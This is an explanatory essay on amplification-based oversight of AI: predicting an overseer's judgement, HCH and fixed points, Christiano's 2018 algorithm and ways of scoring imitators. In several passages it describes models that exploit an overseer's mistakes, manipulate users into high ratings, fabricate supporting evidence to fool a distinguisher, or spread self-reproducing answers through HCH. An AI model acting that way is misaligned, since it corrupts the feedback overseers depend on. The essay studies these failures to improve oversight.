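# Predicting what a human would judge in amplification-based oversight of AI

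## Why an overseer's judgement has to be predicted

Developers often train and check AI systems by asking people to judge the results. A person, called the overseer, picks the better of two chatbot replies or reviews a piece of code and approves it, and the developer uses those verdicts to steer the model. This depends on the overseer seeing enough of the output and understanding what she sees, and both become harder as models become more capable. One family of proposals, mostly from the researcher Paul Christiano and his collaborators, addresses this by training a model to predict what the overseer would say about cases she never examines.

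The volume of AI-assisted work is already straining human reviewers in ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. The company reached the target after ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers were increasingly approving without comment. Engineers did not have to undo changes more often than before, so these data give no sign that lighter review let worse code through. The study also covers only one company, which had no cap on AI spending,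 so the pressure elsewhere may be milder.

The difficulty of some tasks is a separate problem, which more reviewers would not necessarily fix. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither perform these tasks nor take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an AI drafts a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted.

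Overseers also don't reliably notice when a task is too hard for them to judge. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of which had silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They caught defects much more often on some tasks than on others, but their confidence stayed about the same.

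### The report-summary example

In a hypothetical example, an overseer has to judge whether a one-page summary is faithful to a 400-page report on the safety of a dam. After skimming the contents page and the conclusions, she puts the chance that it is faithful at 60%. If she spent three days reading the report, she would put it at 20%, because several chapters qualify the conclusions in ways that the summary leaves out. The model that wrote the summary has processed all 400 pages, including a table in an annex that directly contradicts the summary's main claim. She would probably miss that table even in three days, which is why her estimate would not fall to zero.

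"The right judgement" about this summary could mean any of four things:

- What the overseer says now, which is 60%. This is the only one that anybody can collect cheaply, and even it is not a fixed quantity. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the point that different ways of asking a question interact differently with people's biases, and so yield better or worse answers. "Is this faithful?" and "What is the worst omission you can find?" might well leave her at different numbers.
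- What she would say with more time or with help. That is 20% after three days, and perhaps some other figure if an assistant pointed her to the right chapters. Until she actually does the reading, the 20% is an ascribed judgement, meaning one attributed to a person who has not given it.
- What the model believes, which is something close to 0%. "Believes" is shorthand for information that the model carries and that bears on the question. Nobody can simply read it off, and the model's printed answer need not reflect it.
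- What is true. The summary is unfaithful, whatever anyone thinks of it.

A predictor trained on the overseer's glances will output 60% for this summary, which is what she would say. Collecting more glances makes it better at outputting 60%, but doesn't move it towards 20%, let alone towards the table in the annex. So how accurately a model predicts a judgement is no evidence of how good that judgement is.

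Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found some of these gaps in real data. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, 475 people checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among raters matched it 80.6% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing them search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%.

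"With help" in the list above can mean very different things. In that experiment, when the assistant showed its explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, people relied on it too heavily. Once raters had some practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping them. The experiment also used labels from other, high-quality human raters as its stand-in for the truth, so it could not have detected errors that careful people share. It's not obvious what else one could use for a question like "is this summary faithful?", which depends partly on which omissions matter.

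*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a demanding target for oversight. The human's feedback should be as good as if she understood all of the system's reasons for its output and could reflect on the decision without limit. For the dam report, an overseer who had the annex table, knew what it implied, and could take as long as she liked would arrive at roughly 0%. The rest of the oversight process has to close the gap between 60% and that figure.

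### One pass through amplification and distillation

Amplification means giving the overseer help, usually copies of the current model that answer sub-questions, so that she judges better than she would alone. With the dam report, she might split the 400 pages into twenty parts, give each part to a copy of the model, and ask whether anything in it contradicts the summary's main claim. She reads the twenty short replies, follows up on two, and after an hour arrives at 25% (again an invented figure), which is most of the way to the answer she would reach in three days.

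An hour per summary is still too slow for everyday use, so the developer collects many such judgements and trains a faster model to reproduce the amplified overseer's answers. This step is called distillation. Given a report and a summary, the new model produces an answer such as 25% directly, without working through the twenty parts. The developer then uses this model as the assistant for the next round. It can handle bigger sub-questions than the previous model, so the overseer working with copies of it should make better judgements, which become the next training target.

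Christiano and colleagues start the loop with a model that answers at random, so at first the overseer gets useless replies and manages by herself. The model learns to answer the questions she can answer unaided, and those simple answers then help her with slightly harder ones. At each step, the model has something to learn from if ten copies and a coordinator do even 10% better than one copy. Carried on indefinitely, the process aims at an idealisation called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Pace's *Humans Consulting HCH* explains this as a person who can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a copy of himself, and so on.

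The 2018 experiments tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The loop learned them almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers did. However, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, came closer, with a task much like the dam report. They had a model summarise short sections of a novel, then summarise the summaries, up to the level of the whole book. People judged the higher-level summaries by reading the lower-level ones instead of the novel. This help made judging affordable, since reading the entire book for each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. But only about 5% of the book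 summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, and many left out important details or missed the broader context. An overseer who sees only summaries of the parts would plausibly struggle to catch those faults. Similarly, amplification gets the dam overseer to 0% only if the copy that holds the annex reports the table to her.

### Predicting an answer and predicting a rating

A human predictor is a model trained to output the answer or rating that the overseer would give. Christiano and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that imitates how the person picks sub-questions and combines the replies. The choice between predicting answers and predicting ratings has large consequences.

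A model can predict the overseer's own answer, for example by writing the summary of the dam report that she would have written. It can also predict the rating she would give an existing answer, such as another model's summary. She usually finds rating easier than writing an answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that people can evaluate an output more quickly and cheaply than they can write a good one, and that comparing two outputs yields information that a single demonstration doesn't contain.

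Wu and colleagues first trained a model to copy summaries that people had written. They then asked people which of two model summaries was better, trained a reward model to predict those preferences, and trained the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scored highly. This summariser did clearly better than the one trained only to copy.

That advantage comes with a risk that copying mostly avoids. A model that imitates the overseer's own summaries tends to make her mistakes about as often as she does, but a model that searches for whatever she would rate highest will also find summaries that exploit her mistakes. If her ratings come from a glance, the best-scoring summary of the dam report is the one that looks most faithful to a reader who has skimmed the conclusions, and leaving out the annex table doesn't lower its score. Christiano and colleagues describe a version of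 this worry in which a system that maximises users' reported satisfaction ends up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings. This can happen even when the predictor of ratings is perfectly accurate. Proposals that let a system choose its actions by predicted approval have the same problem.

### What prediction saves

If an overseer judges 1% of 10,000 summaries and a model predicts her judgement on the rest, she only has to judge 100. The 1% figure comes from Christiano's post *implementing our considered judgment*, where a question-answering machine requests the person's help with probability 1% and otherwise predicts what the person would have said.

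The saving matters most for slow judgements, which a person reaches through extended reading, research or discussion. At three days each, judging 10,000 summaries would take 30,000 working days, or about 136 years for someone who works 220 days a year. Judging one per cent of them would take 300 days, which is still more than a year of one person's time, but an organisation could pay for it. The non-profit Ought worked on this trade-off in its project *Predicting Slow Judgments*. A judgement on, for instance, whether a politician's claim was true could take five hours, so Ought collected many quick guesses and few slow judgements, and used the guesses as noisy evidence in learning to predict the slow judgements.

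The 100 summaries the overseer judges must be an IID ("independent and identically distributed") sample, drawn at random from the same distribution of cases on which the model will be used. If she judged 100 summaries of two-page press releases, she would learn little about how well the predictor does on 400-page reports. The post gives an extreme example. Nearly all randomly generated questions are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question anyone would want to ask. The sampling also has to continue, because the questions change as the models do. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed this on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in relation to debate, a similar scheme in which a person judges arguments between two models. She said a model can learn to imitate the judge, so people need not supply every verdict, but it needs fresh human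 verdicts as the arguments change.

The 1% applies only once a good predictor exists, and getting one may take far more human effort. Christiano's post assumes a very powerful predictor with a long record of past questions and answers to learn from. In the 2018 toy experiments, the training loop queried its stand-in for the human between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task. That is far fewer than the tens of millions of labelled examples that ordinary training needed, but it would still be a lot of work if each answer took a person three days of reading. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries.

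Checking a random 1% is also much better for measuring typical error than for finding rare disasters. If the predictor gets 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries wrong, her 100 checks will almost certainly catch some of the errors, and on average about ten. If it gets only ten wrong, but those ten cover the dams that fail, her checks will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

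## Specifying the judgement: a person who can consult copies of themselves

The question "What would the overseer say about this summary?" has a definite answer only once someone specifies the conditions under which she judges it. With the dam report, the answer was 60% after a glance and 20% after three days of reading, but other conditions matter besides time. The table starts from the three-day reading and changes one condition at a time. Its figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

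| What changes | The condition | Estimate that the summary is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The overseer, rested, with three days and the report | 20% |
| The person | A flood engineer who always opens the annexes first | 3% |
| Her state | She has just caught two bad errors in another summary by the same model | 12% |
| Time | Ten minutes | 60% |
| Information | A colleague mentions the table in the annex | 2% |
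| Tools | Software that flags figures in the report that conflict with the summary | 4% |

Any of these could be described as "what a human would say", so a developer who trains a model to predict human judgement has chosen one of the rows, or a mix of them, even if nobody wrote the choice down.

More time doesn't always make up for missing information. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives the example of "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?", which a person can't answer by reflection unless she has measurements or can collect them. He doubts that this matters much when the question is what a machine should do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment. Even if the judgement were defined so that the person already knew the result of every possible experiment, the machine wouldn't have those results and would still need to run the experiment before it could act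 on them.

### Considered judgement as a fixed point

Christiano's definition fixes the person (himself), his starting state and surroundings, and a period of a few days. He can use all the normal tools, including programming, experiments and conversations with friends. He can also use a hypothetical machine that instantly returns his considered judgement on any other question.

He wants this tool because the answer to a complicated question usually depends on the answers to many others. For example, the length of a flight depends on the weather and the competence of the crew, which depends on each crew member, and so on. Whether the dam summary is faithful depends on which chapters qualify the conclusions and how much each qualification matters to someone deciding about the dam.

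Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte each. J is a function that takes a question file and immediately returns an answer file. The person receives a question Q, works on it for a few days, calling J as often as she likes, and then writes her answer. R(J) is the function that maps each question Q to the answer she would write if she could call J.

If J always returns blank files, R(J) is what she concludes after thinking alone for a few days. If we then use that function as the new J, R(J) is what she concludes with help from copies of herself who have each thought alone for a few days. She can always pass on J's answer, so R(J) ought to be at least as good as J in some sense. J reflects her considered judgement when J = R(J), that is, when she consults J, thinks for days, and writes exactly what J's answer would have been. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium,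 since further reflection leaves her views unchanged.

It isn't obvious that any such J exists. Christiano appeals to Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set (in finitely many dimensions) into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. To apply the theorem, let J draw its answer to each question from a probability distribution. There are only finitely many files of up to a gigabyte, so J is a finite, though extremely long, list of probabilities. The set of all such lists is closed, bounded and convex, and R maps it into itself. R is also continuous, because she can make only a limited number of calls in a few days, so a tiny change in the probabilities of J's replies makes only a tiny change in the probabilities of what she writes.

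The randomness is necessary. Suppose that, given some yes-or-no question, she asks J the same question and writes the opposite of J's answer. If J answers yes with probability p, then R(J) answers yes with probability 1 − p. J = R(J) therefore requires p = 1/2, so J cannot always give the same answer to this question.

Suppose she copies J's reply instead. If J answers yes with probability p, so does R(J), which makes every value of p a fixed point. If she handled the dam summary this way, "90% likely to be faithful" and "0%" would both be fixed points. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point whether or not the person is careful, so the existence of one is no evidence that its answers are good. Christiano's optimism rests on a separate claim, that at least one good strategy for using J exists and that people can find it.

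### A good strategy for chess

In chess, the strategy is easy to find. Suppose the person is asked whether White can force a win from a given position. If it is White's turn, she lists the legal moves, asks J whether White can force a win from each resulting position, and answers yes if J answers yes for at least one. If it is Black's turn, she does the same with Black's moves but answers yes only if J answers yes for all of them. If the game is already over, she reads off the result without calling J.

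Say White has three moves and J answers no, yes and no. She answers yes. That is right as long as J's middle answer is right, and J's middle answer came from the same procedure applied one move later. So the whole thing can be proved by induction:

1. She is right about every finished game, because those answers don't depend on J.
2. If J is right about every position from which the game must end within n moves, then R(J) is right about every position from which it must end within n + 1.
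3. J = R(J), so J is right about those positions too, and the argument repeats for n + 2 and beyond.

She needs to know the rules of chess, but she doesn't need to be any good at it.

The proof fails if the game can loop, as chess can when positions repeat. Suppose White's only move that doesn't lose leads from position A to position B, and Black's only legal reply leads back to A. Then White wins from A if and only if White wins from B. Answering "yes, White wins" for both positions is consistent, and so is answering "no" for both, although the game is a draw. Christiano notes that such a cycle could receive any value. The person can prevent this by stating in each question how many moves remain before the game counts as drawn. That number falls with every move, so no question leads back to itself.

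The same approach works for long computations. If she is asked for the result of a program that fits in a gigabyte of memory, she carries out one step by hand and asks J for the result of running the program from the resulting state.

It also works for searches, though with more risk. To find the worst omission in the dam summary, she could split the report into halves, ask J for the worst omission in each half, and keep the worse of the two. Nine rounds of halving reduce 400 pages to single pages. She only has to compare two candidates reliably, not find the worst omission herself. But this has the same weakness as searching for whatever she would rate highest, and Christiano acknowledges that the result may be very persuasive without being accurate.

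Most questions don't break down as neatly as chess. His example is "How could I best get to the moon?", where he still expects that considering every intermediate question exhaustively would help a person a great deal. He also thinks she can use J to look for better methods, by asking how to approach the question. A four-year-old wouldn't think to ask that, and would play terrible chess even with J to consult. Whether adults are past some threshold that the four-year-old hasn't reached is a separate question, called universality.

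### HCH and the versions one could build

HCH, the idealisation that repeated amplification aims at, has the same structure with fewer details. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person called Hugh has a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer if he had the machine. Christiano considers this the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he says it has plenty of problems. In an earlier version of the post, he called it "a pretty problematic model" without many competitors.

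The definition leaves some details open. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and of how long that person may think. The time limit also has to exclude the time Hugh spends waiting for the machine, since otherwise the copies would use up his thinking time.

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion stops. If Hugh responds to a question by passing it to the machine, the simulated Hugh does the same, and nobody does any work. The user Vaniver replied that some strategies do fail in this way, but others succeed. Hugh can answer simple questions directly and split harder ones into parts. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and ask about each one separately. A copy who gets nowhere can report that, and the Hugh who asked him can try another approach.

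Nobody can run infinitely many perfect copies of Hugh, so Christiano also defines versions that one could build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, which is different from P's prediction of HCH. To train HCHᴾ, a developer can let a real person consult the current predictor and record what she says. No such record exists for the infinite tree, so P would have to predict HCH without ever seeing a correct answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than a direct prediction of HCH would, but it is much easier to implement.

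Harth suggested building HCHᴾ one level at a time, much like the amplification loop. Level 0 predicts the person's unaided answers, and each later level predicts her answers when she can consult the level below. Suppose that in the time allowed she can read one page of the dam report or ask ten questions. Level 0 can then handle one page, level 1 ten, level 2 a hundred and level 3 a thousand. The infinite limit can't be reached, but level 3 is enough for the 400-page report. Every level needs its own round of training, and any mistakes P learns at one level affect the help she gets at the next.

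In a second version, a system produces whatever output a human would rate highest after consulting that same system. In a third, a market forecasts what a human would say after consulting the market. None of the three versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders it is made from. Christiano's intuition was that the rating version could probably match the abilities of its underlying learner, and that the other two probably couldn't match those of their predictor or traders. He also thought that the more guarded the human is about what she accepts from the machine, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect her interests.

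### Longer conversations and shorter messages

In the original version, now usually called weak HCH, Hugh sends a question to a copy of himself and gets back an answer. Suppose the dam overseer asks a copy about chapter 7 and hears that "one table looks worrying". She can't ask that copy which table it meant, so she has to put a new question to a fresh copy that remembers nothing about the chapter.

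Strong HCH removes this limit with two additions, which Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes. The first is dialogue, which lets the overseer send follow-up messages to a copy that has already read the chapter, or go back to the copy as it was before her last message and ask something different. The second is pointers, which are labels that stand for a piece of data without showing it. She can pass a label for the full report to a copy without reading the report herself, and that copy can open only the part it needs. Without pointers, even sorting a list of a million items would fail, because nobody could hand the first person the list.

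Accounts of strong HCH differ on how copies share information. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, describes copies that talk to each other directly and share a memory they can all write to. Ought prefers data that nobody can alter once it exists. Each copy can then follow a simple instruction, which is to return whatever is most helpful to the person who asked it the question. If a change could affect distant copies without passing through that person, a copy would no longer know what it was supposed to do.

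Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, can show how much difference the pointers make. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) describes a human simulating a computer, one step per copy. In weak HCH, each message must contain the computer's whole memory, so the memory must be small enough for a person to copy. Weak HCH can therefore handle all problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question. A follow-up post extended the result to problems solvable in exponential time. In strong HCH, each person changes one symbol and passes on pointers to the rest of the memory, which makes it possible to solve any problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually.

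These results assume that the model imitates perfectly and that the human never makes mistakes. A commenter on the post doubted that complexity classes describe people at all, because he can solve small examples of a problem that is hard in general but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as easy. The theorems show how the structure scales, but not that a real overseer could use it to check a dam report.

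Other versions deliberately show each person very little, partly for safety, since a long document leaves more room for a mistaken or manipulative argument. In a scheme called meta-execution, a person who would normally read a question gets a label for it instead, and decides what to do by asking about its parts. Ought's example breaks the question down to single letters. Label 1 stands for "the question that starts with word 2 and continues with words 3", and word 2 is in turn a letter followed by more letters. If reading the whole message would make the person malfunction, analysing it in pieces might prevent that.

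Dividing a question among copies leaves each copy with less context. A person who sees one row of the annex table can't tell that it contradicts the summary unless she also receives the claim it contradicts. Ought raises the more general worry that every step could look sensible to the person taking it while the whole computation goes wrong, because nobody sees enough of it to notice. It suggests letting a person turn the record of the entire computation into data and ask copies to examine it. Ought admits that this may be circular, since it relies on people being able to reason about a large computation in small pieces, which is the ability in doubt.

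### Answers that reproduce themselves

Christiano describes a particularly bad fixed point. Suppose there is an answer V that anyone who reads it will give as her own answer, whatever question she is working on. If J returns V for every question, the person consults J, reads V and writes V. Then J = R(J), and V is her "considered judgement" about everything. The commenter cousin_it raised the same problem for HCH, with a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person into repeating it.

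Christiano thinks the extreme case is unlikely. Some questions are easy enough to answer without calling J, and she probably wouldn't respond to those with V. It's also unclear whether any text has this power over a person. He takes a weaker version more seriously, in which a bad answer distorts the answers to related questions without being copied exactly, and those answers distort others in turn. For example, a copy might wrongly conclude that annexes to safety reports are usually out of date. Copies working on other parts of the dam report might hear this and skip the annexes, and their replies would then make the claim look well established.

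Christiano replies that a person with J can be extraordinarily cautious. Before each step, she can ask J whether the step might introduce an error. She can repeat a check in several ways and see whether the results agree. Before reading an answer, she can ask whether reading it might lead her into a mistake. She can also divide the work into much smaller questions than she would bother with in real life. He compares this to running a computer on unreliable parts, which works only if the correction step removes more errors than it introduces. His intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they arise.

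A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose every answer relies on ten sub-answers, and a single bad one that she fails to catch makes the answer wrong. If 1% of the sub-answers are bad and she catches 95% of those, about 0.5% of the answers one level up will be wrong. If she catches only 80%, about 2% will be wrong, and the rate will double again at the next level. To keep the error rate from rising, she has to catch at least 90% of the bad sub-answers, even before counting any new mistakes she makes.

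The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the copies are the same person. Zhu's FAQ describes reliability amplification, a method Christiano proposed that combines several answers that are each right most of the time. If five independent copies are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. But if a clever argument fools one copy of the dam overseer, it will probably fool the other four, and a vote won't help. The checks have the same weakness, because J also answers the question "could reading this lead me into a mistake?", and a sufficiently bad J would answer no.

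A second method, called security amplification, tries to address this problem by shrinking the set of inputs that make the whole group of copies "go insane". Zhu lists worst-case guarantees of reliability and security among the most important open problems in Christiano's programme. So the reply is a plausible hope, but nobody has shown that careful people's scrutiny would be good enough.

### Questions that lead back to themselves

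A set of questions is well-founded if every chain of sub-questions ends in a question that the person answers without help. The chess questions become well-founded once each one includes a count of the moves left. When the questions are well-founded, only one J is possible for a given person, because the answers at the bottom don't depend on J and each level's answers determine those of the level above. Bad answers can still spread upwards, but each starts with a mistake by a particular copy, which a careful check might find.

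In a cycle, a bad answer can persist even though no copy has made a mistake given what J told it. Position A counts as a win because position B does, and B counts as a win because A does. Real questions easily form cycles. How much an omission matters in the dam summary might depend on how far the report's flood data can be trusted, which might depend on how careful the report's authors were. The overseer might judge their care partly by whether they treated the omitted point as important.

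Some uses of J are deliberately cyclic. After finding her best candidate for the worst omission, the overseer can ask J "What is the worst omission?", the same question she is working on, and adopt J's answer if it beats her own. If she has any chance of finding the worst omission herself, the only stable answer is one that she would never replace. She therefore gets the benefit of an enormous search by asking one question. But she keeps whichever answer looks worse to her, so the process favours whatever looks worst, including a supposed omission that misleading text has made look devastating. Christiano calls this trick dangerous. If scrutiny can't catch such failures, he would restrict the system to well-founded questions to avoid this hidden optimisation. Replying to cousin_it, he agreed that HCH with cyclic questions has a whole class of solutions, even after one has specified the human.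 He said that if one of them is bad, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

The simplest way to rule out cycles is to set a budget. In Ought's scheme, the person at the top has a fixed number of calls. Whenever she asks a sub-question, she gives part of her remaining budget to the copy who answers it, so every chain of sub-questions must end. Vaniver suggested passing along the list of earlier questions, which would let a copy notice that it has been asked the original question again.

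Neither method removes the circular dependence between the dam questions. Somebody still has to break the circle by guessing, perhaps that the flood data are sound, and the final answer may depend on that guess. The answer may also depend on the budget, since an overseer with 20 calls might never reach the annex that she would find with 2,000. A developer who uses a budget therefore has to specify its size, along with the person and her state, time, information and tools.

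## Training a model to predict the person's answers

The equation J = R(J) defines considered judgement but doesn't produce answers. To use it, a developer needs a machine that outputs J's answers without a person working for days on every question. Christiano's *implementing our considered judgment* describes how to build one from a hypothetical, extremely good predictor. The 2018 amplification experiments used two small neural networks instead.

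### The log of questions and answers

The imaginary predictor is a function, Predict, that takes a sequence of records and outputs a guess at the next one. Christiano assumes that it can also make reasonable predictions about itself. The developer keeps a log L in which each question is always followed immediately by the person's answer. To answer a new question Q, the machine adds Q to the end of a copy of the log and runs Predict on the result, so its answer is J(Q) = Predict(L + Q).

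For 99% of questions, nothing else happens. The other 1% trigger a training step, and the developer picks them with a source of randomness that Predict can't foresee. In Christiano's first version, the training step goes like this:

1. The machine answers the user's question as usual.
2. It generates a training question Q at random.
3. The person works on Q for a few days and calls J as often as she likes. Each call takes only one prediction.
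4. The developer adds Q and her answer to the log.

If Predict never made mistakes, this would be enough. R(J)'s answer to Q always comes right after Q in the log, so a perfect prediction of the entry after Q is R(J)'s answer, and therefore J = R(J).

With an imperfect predictor, the procedure fails because of step 2. A predictor that does well on random questions, nearly all of them gibberish, may still do badly on the questions that users ask. The person's entries in the log are unreliable too. If 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about scientific method, she would reasonably suspect that something odd was going on, and it's hard to say what she would write. Nobody could test this either, because the coin flips would essentially never produce such a question.

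Christiano's repair is to have Predict supply the training questions as well. The log now contains two kinds of entry. A 0 means that a question and its answer follow, and a 1 means that only a question follows. The new training step is:

1. The machine answers the user's question, using Predict(L + 0 + question).
2. It adds a 1 to a copy of the log and asks Predict what comes next. The result is a training question Q, of the kind that the log suggests will come up.
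3. The person answers Q, calling J as she works.
4. The machine picks one question, Q*, at random from all those that J answered in steps 1 and 3. It then flips a coin. On heads, it adds a 0, Q and her answer to the log. On tails, it adds a 1 and Q*.

Predict learns how she answers from the entries that start with 0, and what people ask from those that start with 1. As it gets better at predicting what people ask, the training questions become more like the ones J has to handle, including the sub-questions she asks along the way.

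The sub-questions weaken the guarantee somewhat. If she makes nine calls to J whenever she works on a question, only one of the ten candidates for Q* comes from a user, so about a tenth of the training questions will resemble users' questions. If Predict is wrong about 1% of the training questions, it could be wrong about as many as 10% of the users' questions.

Her answers can also depend on things that aren't in the log. For example, her view of a dam report might change after a week of heavy rain. Christiano suggests adding regular sensor readings to the log so that Predict has the same context she does.

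### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues had no perfect predictor, so they used two networks. The main model, X, takes a question and outputs an answer. The human predictor, H′, imitates how the person H uses X, by predicting her next sub-question or her final answer. For the dam report, H′ would learn to output the sub-question "Does chapter 7 qualify the main conclusion?" and X would learn to answer it from the text.

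Four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question, H answers it with help from X, and the system saves the full transcript of sub-questions, replies and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts, learning to predict each of H's decisions.
3. The system draws more questions and answers them with H′ in place of H, again with help from X. It saves each question with its final answer.
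4. X trains on those pairs, learning to produce the final answer directly.

The person therefore takes part only in the first process. H′ can generate as many training pairs for X as the developer has computing power for, and learning how she divides up questions should take far fewer examples than learning to answer them. But H′ must keep learning, because H will respond differently as X's replies improve. The third process uses an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training more stable in early tests.

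Neither H nor H′ sees all the material that a question is about. They can only ask about small pieces of it, and the system answers the simplest questions ("Is there a link from x to y?") correctly without using X. X receives all the material, and once it has learned the answers, it need not reproduce the division into sub-questions and may find shortcuts instead.

The role of H went to a hand-coded algorithm, which broke up the questions in the five puzzles as follows.

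| Puzzle | Question | How the algorithm breaks it up | Queries to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask where it is after half the repeats, then ask the same question starting from there | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two values in it, and combine them | 6,000 |
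| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a partly open pattern? | Fill the first open digit with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Ask for the first stop on the way, ask how far y is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

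Training began with puzzles of size 8, and the size increased towards 64 each time X reached 85% accuracy on its current training pairs. X learned all five kinds of puzzle, but needed about twice as much computation per question as a network trained on the correct answers.

In the shortest-path puzzle, the algorithm uses the kind of cyclic question that Christiano had called dangerous. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, it queries X with that same question. It gets a second candidate by querying X again or picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer to y. This is safe enough in a puzzle, where the system can check whether two points are linked, but with the dam report the algorithm would keep whichever candidate looked worse to the overseer.

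Christiano and colleagues also chose the distribution of training questions by hand, making sure that every sub-question had a reasonable chance of coming up. The earlier procedure had tried to learn this distribution automatically. They say that in a realistic setting, the designer would be responsible for getting it right.

This work, from 2018, used small networks trained from scratch. The 2021 book-summary experiment was a more realistic test because people wrote and judged the summaries. But it split each book by a fixed rule, so it didn't test whether people are good at breaking up questions themselves.

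### Scoring an imitator

Both X and H′ learn by imitation, which can be scored in more than one way. In the standard method, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person wrote.

Suppose the overseer calls 70% of a certain kind of summary faithful, and the model cannot tell these summaries apart. If the model assigns "faithful" a probability of q, its average score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q). This score is highest at q = 0.7, where it is −0.61, compared with −0.93 at q = 0.95. The model therefore scores best by matching how often the overseer gives each answer, including any variation that comes from her being inconsistent. For a long answer, the model predicts one piece of text at a time, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to each piece.

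In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this objective to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. They scored Centaur only on the text recording participants' responses, so training did not reward it for predicting the instructions.

This score's main weakness is that it barely penalises small probabilities of terrible answers. If a model moves 0.1% of its probability from sensible answers to something the overseer would never write, its average score falls by only about 0.001. Training could easily miss a difference that small.

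The other main option is to train a second model, the distinguisher, to tell the person's answers from the imitator's. The imitator gets a higher score the more often the distinguisher mistakes its answers for the person's. In theory, a perfect distinguisher can do no better than guess only if the imitator gives each answer exactly as often as the person does. The imitator has to produce answers but doesn't have to calculate their probabilities. If it regularly writes something that no person would, the distinguisher can learn to detect it.

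In practice, the imitator can do well by sticking to a few safe answers, which makes it less varied than the person. The bigger problem for oversight is that the result depends on what the distinguisher can detect. Suppose the imitator writes "the table on page 212 supports this" in the overseer's style. A distinguisher without access to the report can't tell whether that table exists, so the imitator isn't penalized for making it up. Log probability is also limited, because it doesn't distinguish an important mistake from a trivial difference in wording. But a developer can calculate it on held-out answers without having to trust a second model.

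### The best prediction to expect

Even an excellent learner can't predict the overseer exactly, because her past answers don't reveal everything about her. A more reasonable target is the best prediction anyone could make from those answers.

One way to make this precise is to imagine a panel of K experts, each with a complete theory of how the person answers questions, stated in probabilities. The system isn't told which experts are reliable. When a new question arrives, it compares the predictions of the experts who have done well so far. If they roughly agree, it outputs their prediction. If they disagree, it outputs "don't know", asks the person, and uses her answer to give less weight to the experts who predicted badly.

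If one of the experts is right, then with high probability every prediction the system commits to gives a probability within ε of that expert's. The number of questions the overseer has to answer grows roughly as K/ε², where K is the number of experts. With 1,000 experts and ε = 0.05, that is about 400,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving ε would quadruple the number. No overseer could answer that many questions if each took days.

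It's also doubtful that any expert is exactly right. Real experts are predictors with limited computing power, and one might use all of it on the kinds of question that decide the ranking. It could then displace experts that are better on everything else.

Even if the assumption holds, predictions that are close on each question separately may not be close on the whole set. Suppose two estimates of the worst flood the dam could face conflict, and the overseer trusts exactly one. Asked "Is the first estimate sound?" and "Is the second estimate sound?", she will say yes exactly once. The system can't predict which estimate she trusts, so its best prediction for each question is a 50% chance of yes. But if it samples the two answers independently, both will be yes a quarter of the time, and both will be no another quarter of the time.

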